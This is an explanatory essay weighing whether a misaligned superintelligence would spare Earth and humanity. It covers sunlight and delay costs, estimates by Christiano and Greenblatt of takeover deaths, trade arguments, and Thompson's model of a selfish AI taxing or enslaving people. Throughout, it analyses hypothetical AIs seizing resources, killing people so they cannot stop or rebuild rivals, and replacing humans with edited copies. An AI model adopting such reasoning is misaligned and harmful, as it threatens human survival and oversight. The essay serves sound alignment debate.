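A superintelligence that wanted every resource it could reach might consider Earth too small to be worth taking and still block its sunlight. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told the AI for Good Global Summit that AIs will realize most resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Some supporters of rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. But Schmidhuber also predicted that the rest of the light won't keep escaping into space. If an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, Earth will go dark unless the AI leaves a gap.

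Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compared the cost of that gap with a rich man's fortune. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 km at a distance d of about 150 million km, so its share of the light is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. Asking a superintelligence for that light is like asking Bernard Arnault, with his $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but Yudkowsky expects him to say no.

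Commenters objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, and one thought he would probably pay $77 to save an alien species from extinction. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point. He grants that Arnault could spend $77 on anything if he wanted to, but says that almost everything depends on whether he wants to. Arnault's fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of that size, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

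In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an even smaller request. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI with no other planet or star could therefore keep people alive if it wanted to, but without that preference it would have no reason to use even this much energy on them.

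### How much an AI would have to care

Suppose an AI's utility is linear in resources, scaled so that all of them together are worth 1. For now, let the resources be the Sun's light. We then add a preference for sparing Earth, worth v if Earth keeps its sunlight and 0 if it doesn't. The AI's total utility is

- 1 if it takes all the light
- 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + v if it spares Earth.

The superintelligence spares Earth if v is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If v is zero, it takes the light, however small Earth's share is. If v is a billionth, it spares Earth, even though it values everything else it could do with the light a billion times as much. So Earth's small share of the light isn't enough by itself to make the superintelligence spare it, but a very slight preference of the right kind could be enough. The threshold is lower if extra resources lose value as they accumulate. For example, it halves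 if utility is the square root of resources.

Sparing Earth may cost the AI more than sunlight. If c is the full cost, measured on the same scale as v, the AI spares Earth when v is greater than c. People who accept this can still disagree about how large c is, what exactly the AI would value, and whether training would give it such a preference at all.

### What sparing Earth would cost

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would be hard to keep a gap in the collectors lined up with Earth, because collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than Earth does. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook Earth if the AI didn't aim it carefully.

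Even with the whole Sun, an indifferent AI would burn the living things on Earth, like the park in the universe of bits, if they yielded more energy than it used to collect them. Soares makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?* and recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning everything alive would yield at most about ten days of Earth's sunlight, an amount of energy the whole Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second.

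The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thinks delay matters much more than fuel. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, so keeping Earth livable would delay the AI, he guesses by closer to a month than a year. During any delay, more distant galaxies move out of the AI's reach.

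Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also expects a delay of less than a month, and puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. He thinks preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of what AIs could reach. An AI only weakly motivated to spare humans might therefore keep them alive without preserving Earth.

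Once delay is the AI's main loss from sparing Earth, it is less clear what counts as a "slight" preference. Earth's sunlight is a fixed amount, but a delay loses a fraction of everything the AI could ever reach. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes supposed that this fraction is a billionth and amounts to one galaxy of a hundred billion stars. To spare Earth, an AI whose utility is linear in stars would then have to value it more than a hundred billion stars. If the AI lost only the sunlight, valuing Earth at half a billionth of one star would be enough.

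Greenblatt replied that caring slightly means being willing to spend a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. An AI could have such a preference, but this is a stronger assumption than that the AI would rather have Earth than not.

An impatient AI can lose far more from delay. If it discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, postponing all its plans by a month reduces their value by about 0.9%, which is nearly twenty million times Earth's share of the sunlight.

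#### Danger from people and from other AIs

People might also be dangerous to an AI. Soares argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing everyone may be easier than guarding against this. In the discussion of his post, Carl Shulman replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that the energy this required would not be large compared with what people need to live. This seems right for an AI that is fully in control. A weaker one may not have enough guards, and Christiano thinks it might kill many people while taking over, either to carry out threats or because it has no other way to make sure people can't stop it.

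Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and they will eventually divide all resources in proportion to the size of their industries. If one of them loses a month by sparing Earth, its industry will be half the size of its rival's, so it will get a third of all resources instead of half. That loss, a sixth of all resources, is about 370 million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. If both AIs agreed to wait, neither would fall behind, and they would lose only the month. How much an AI gives up by sparing Earth therefore depends heavily on whether rival AIs can make agreements and keep them.

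### What a slight preference would preserve

Christiano's main complaint about Soares's post was that it didn't discuss whether an AI would care about people a tiny amount. He argued that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, such as protecting the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no plausible account of how an AI's mind works that would let us be confident it wouldn't care at all. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, not 99%, and added that even 10% would be unacceptable.

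Soares answered that his post was about a truly indifferent AI. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but he doesn't expect this to save us. People who set out to preserve nature might well change it to end the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI might replace humanity with an improved copy, which Soares counts as killing us.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. These examples illustrate how many things a slight concern for people could mean, and aren't predictions.

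In their argument, sparing people as they are must meet the threshold and also be better for the AI than any other way of satisfying the same preference. Suppose the AI values keeping real people at 10 billionths and keeping edited people at 11 billionths, and must give up 0.45 billionths for either option. Keeping real people is worth more than twenty times what the AI gives up, but it edits them anyway because that leaves it with 10.55 billionths instead of 9.55.

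The outcome also depends on whether the AI has all of our values at a low weight or only some of them. If it had all of them with a combined weight of a billionth, people might get a small but good world. If it had all of them except novelty, it might repeat the same "best" day forever, and a higher weight would only give it more resources to do so.

An AI might escape these problems if it cared about people who already exist. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs trained on human culture may learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would have no reason to create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone and wouldn't accept improved copies as substitutes. Greenblatt likewise observes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. A preference for respecting boundaries is the best answer to the worry about edited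 humans, because it rules out editing people against their will. But it requires the AI to care about how it treats people, not only about how matter ends up.

### Whether training would produce it

Christiano expects AI preferences to be messy, like human preferences, which leaves plenty of room for a little concern about the civilization that built the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data. They suspect that caring a little about almost anything is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny amount, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

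Greenblatt roughly guessed that there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens, would pay them to. He gave a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together, these imply about a 70% chance that AIs would have a small motivation and that it would be enough. After allowing for larger motivations, deaths during the takeover and AIs that actively want to harm people, he estimated that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

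These are guesses, and current experiments can do little to improve them. Asking a model the same question 20 times can't reveal a preference worth a billionth of everything else. Observing good behaviour doesn't help much either because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time today need not be 95% nice, and it may act differently once it has many more options.

### Why trade doesn't guarantee survival

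An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if they had something to sell. The usual argument relies on *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
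|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hotdogs faster than Sylvania does, but it still saves an hour by making 30 extra buns and trading them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Sylvania saves five hours.

The calculation assumes that Sylvania will survive and keep its land. If Freedonia could seize that land and use it to save two hours, it would do better by conquest than by trade. Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight, saying it would be odd if people could use $77 worth of it to make more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could make with it. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use their atoms to build a better trading partner.

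The principle of comparative advantage also doesn't imply that people could live on what they earned. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the principle determines who should do which task to maximize output, not whether the market wage will be enough. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* is more hopeful about human work, because people may keep an advantage in judgement while machines take over routine tasks, but also warns that the principle doesn't determine how the gains are shared.

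If people are already securely protected, comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage does not make people safer if they lack that protection, because the resources they use are too valuable to the AI.

### A selfish AI that holds back

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a selfish AI might have reasons not to take everything. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce, to make paperclips. Thompson assumes that human zinc production remains useful to the AI even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently itself, because its computing power is worth more in other work. He then considers four situations, most of them worse for people than the one before.

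| Situation | What people can do | What the AI does | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs people less than the theft would |
| The AI has equally strong rivals | Move production to a rival | Takes only part of the zinc | The AI is patient enough |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | Nothing | Taxes people | The AI is patient enough |
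| The AI has a single chance to take zinc | Produce only what they need | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough |

In the last case, the AI pays because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. If it would gain 25 from buying zinc and 20 from ignoring people, it pays in advance as long as it values a gain in the next period at least 80% as much as the same gain now.

The second and third cases depend on the same inequality. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything at once, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period if it takes only a part. With a discount factor of δ, it holds back if

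T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose the AI can steal 100 at once (S) or collect 40 in tax each period (T). After a theft it gets only 10 each period (s), because people who have lost everything produce little. The AI then taxes them if its discount factor δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.9, taxation is worth 400 to it and theft only 190. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient, which means a high δ, because they have no natural lifespan.

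The result depends on s being smaller than T, meaning that the AI gets less from a ruined humanity than from a taxed one. If the AI could instead clear the land and fill it with machines that produce 60 in every later period, theft would be worth 640 at δ = 0.9, and it would beat taxation at every other discount factor too. More patience would make the machines more attractive. Thompson's model therefore applies to a period when people are still among the best producers of something the AI wants, and it gives no reason to expect that period to last.

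An AI that holds back might still treat people badly. Thompson accepts that his patient AI might enslave people, and argues that it would then keep them healthy and educated if that made them more productive.

He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people might pay it to stop if they could agree on terms and enforce them. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted and could not just take, and they would have little to offer an AI that needs nothing from them.
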